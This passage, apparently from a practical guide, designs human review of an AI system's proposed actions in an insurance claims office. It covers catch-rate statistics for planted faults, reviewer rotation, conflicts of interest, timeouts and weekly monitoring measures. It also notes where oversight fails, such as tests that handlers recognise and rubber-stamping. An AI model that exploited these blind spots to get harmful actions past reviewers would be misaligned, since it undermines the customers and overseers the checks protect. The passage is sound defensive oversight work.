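If a handler catches 14 of 20 harmful requests, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. With nine harmful requests in the queue each day, they would stop between about four and nearly eight. A colleague who catches 17 of 20 may be no better at the job, so it would be unfair to discipline the first handler or reward the second based on these results.

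The office learns more from the team's combined results than from one handler's. In the same four weeks, the four handlers get 80 tests between them, and if they catch 56 (again 70%), the interval narrows to between 59% and 79%. But if the tests cover four types of fault equally, there are only 20 of each, and the interval for each type is as wide as it was for one handler. The office should therefore concentrate its tests on the few faults that would cost customers or the company most.

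All these intervals are valid only if the tests are a fair sample of real faults. A supervisor can only plant faults she has thought of, so the true catch rate for unfamiliar ones is probably lower.

### Rotation and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues recommend using a missed test as a trigger for a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose that employers enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly practise doing the work without AI, so that they keep the knowledge they need to judge it. Their position paper draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment. The suggestions are sensible, but nobody has shown how much they would improve a queue like this one.

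The office has enough spare time to try them. Three handlers can work on the queue while the fourth checks the random sample and handles a few claims without an AI draft. They can change places every 75 minutes, so that each spends a quarter of the five hours away from the queue. Checking the sample takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day in total.

Rotation lengthens the wait for an answer. With three people on the queue and 154 requests a day, including tests, each person gets about 10.3 an hour, and the average time to an answer rises from 8 minutes to about 13. At each changeover, a handler should finish or formally hand over any request she owns before she leaves, or it will sit under her name for 75 minutes.

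Mitchell and colleagues also argue that nobody should review an AI system's output if they benefit from its approval. In the claims office, this rules out a team leader whose bonus depends on the number of claims closed. It also rules out targets that reward handlers for speed, since a target of 20 requests an hour would leave three minutes for a four-minute review. Whoever writes the selection rules shouldn't be the only person to judge the random sample, because every harmful action in it counts against those rules. With only four handlers, the office may have to borrow somebody from another team to help judge the sample.

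### Settings for each kind of request

The timeouts have to fit the waiting times. If the average is 13 minutes, the formula implies that about 1% of requests, or one or two a day, take longer than an hour, so it is reasonable to pass a request to another handler after an hour. A ten-minute timeout would expire for about 45% of requests, so requests that need a decision that quickly have to go to the front of the list. If all three handlers are busy, the request at the front waits 80 seconds on average for one to become free.

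| Request | Channel | Evidence | Timeout | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment, usually from an email | Claims page, with an email alert | Invoice, policy clause, earlier payments on the same claim | 1 hour, then another handler | The payment waits, and a supervisor sees it that evening |
| New bank account for a payout | Claims page, after a call to the number already on file | Old and new account, and how the request arrived | 1 working day | The payout waits, and the old account stays on file |
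| Refusal or reduction of a claim | Claims page | Customer's account, photographs, policy clause | 2 working days | No letter goes out, and a supervisor decides |
| Tow truck for a stranded caller | Live transfer | Location, policy status, anything the voice agent has promised | 2 minutes | The software sends the truck, up to $200 |
| Answer about cover in a chat | Claims page, with a chat alert | The whole chat and the policy clause | 10 minutes | The customer gets a time for a written answer |
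| Acknowledgement or appointment | No review | A stored copy for the random sample | None | The software sends it |

Each request has one owner, approving takes as many clicks as refusing, and the page sets out the evidence as the consent ledger does. For refusals, the handler notes her own view before seeing the AI system's proposal, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend.

The tow truck is the only reviewed request that goes ahead without an answer. An unnecessary truck costs the insurer $200 at most, while a driver who waits beside a motorway is in danger. If the cap were $5,000, the office would need a second handler on call instead.

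### What to measure each week

| Measure | What to expect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught | About 14 of 20 across the team | Handlers may recognise the tests, and real faults may be harder |
| Harmful actions in the random sample | None or one in 100 | A week with none is about as likely as not, even if three slip through every day |
| Sound requests among ten refusals, from a second look | Seven or eight, at the rates used above | The number also falls if handlers refuse only the most obvious faults |
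| Review time for simple and complicated requests | About 4 minutes on average, and longer for complicated ones | An open page doesn't mean that anybody is reading it |
| Time to an answer, and requests that expire | 13 minutes, with about 1% over an hour | Rubber-stamping improves both |

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer may later use the data to judge performance. The office can reduce that risk by giving managers only team totals and showing individual test results to the handler and whoever arranges her training.

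It also helps to decide beforehand which result will lead to action. If the team's true catch rate is 70%, it will catch nine or fewer of 20 planted faults by chance in about one week in 60. The office could agree to respond to a result that low by giving each handler fewer requests the following week, borrowing staff or cancelling other work to make this possible. If the true rate dropped to 50%, a given week would produce a result that low only about 41% of the time, so the office would typically need two or three weeks to notice.
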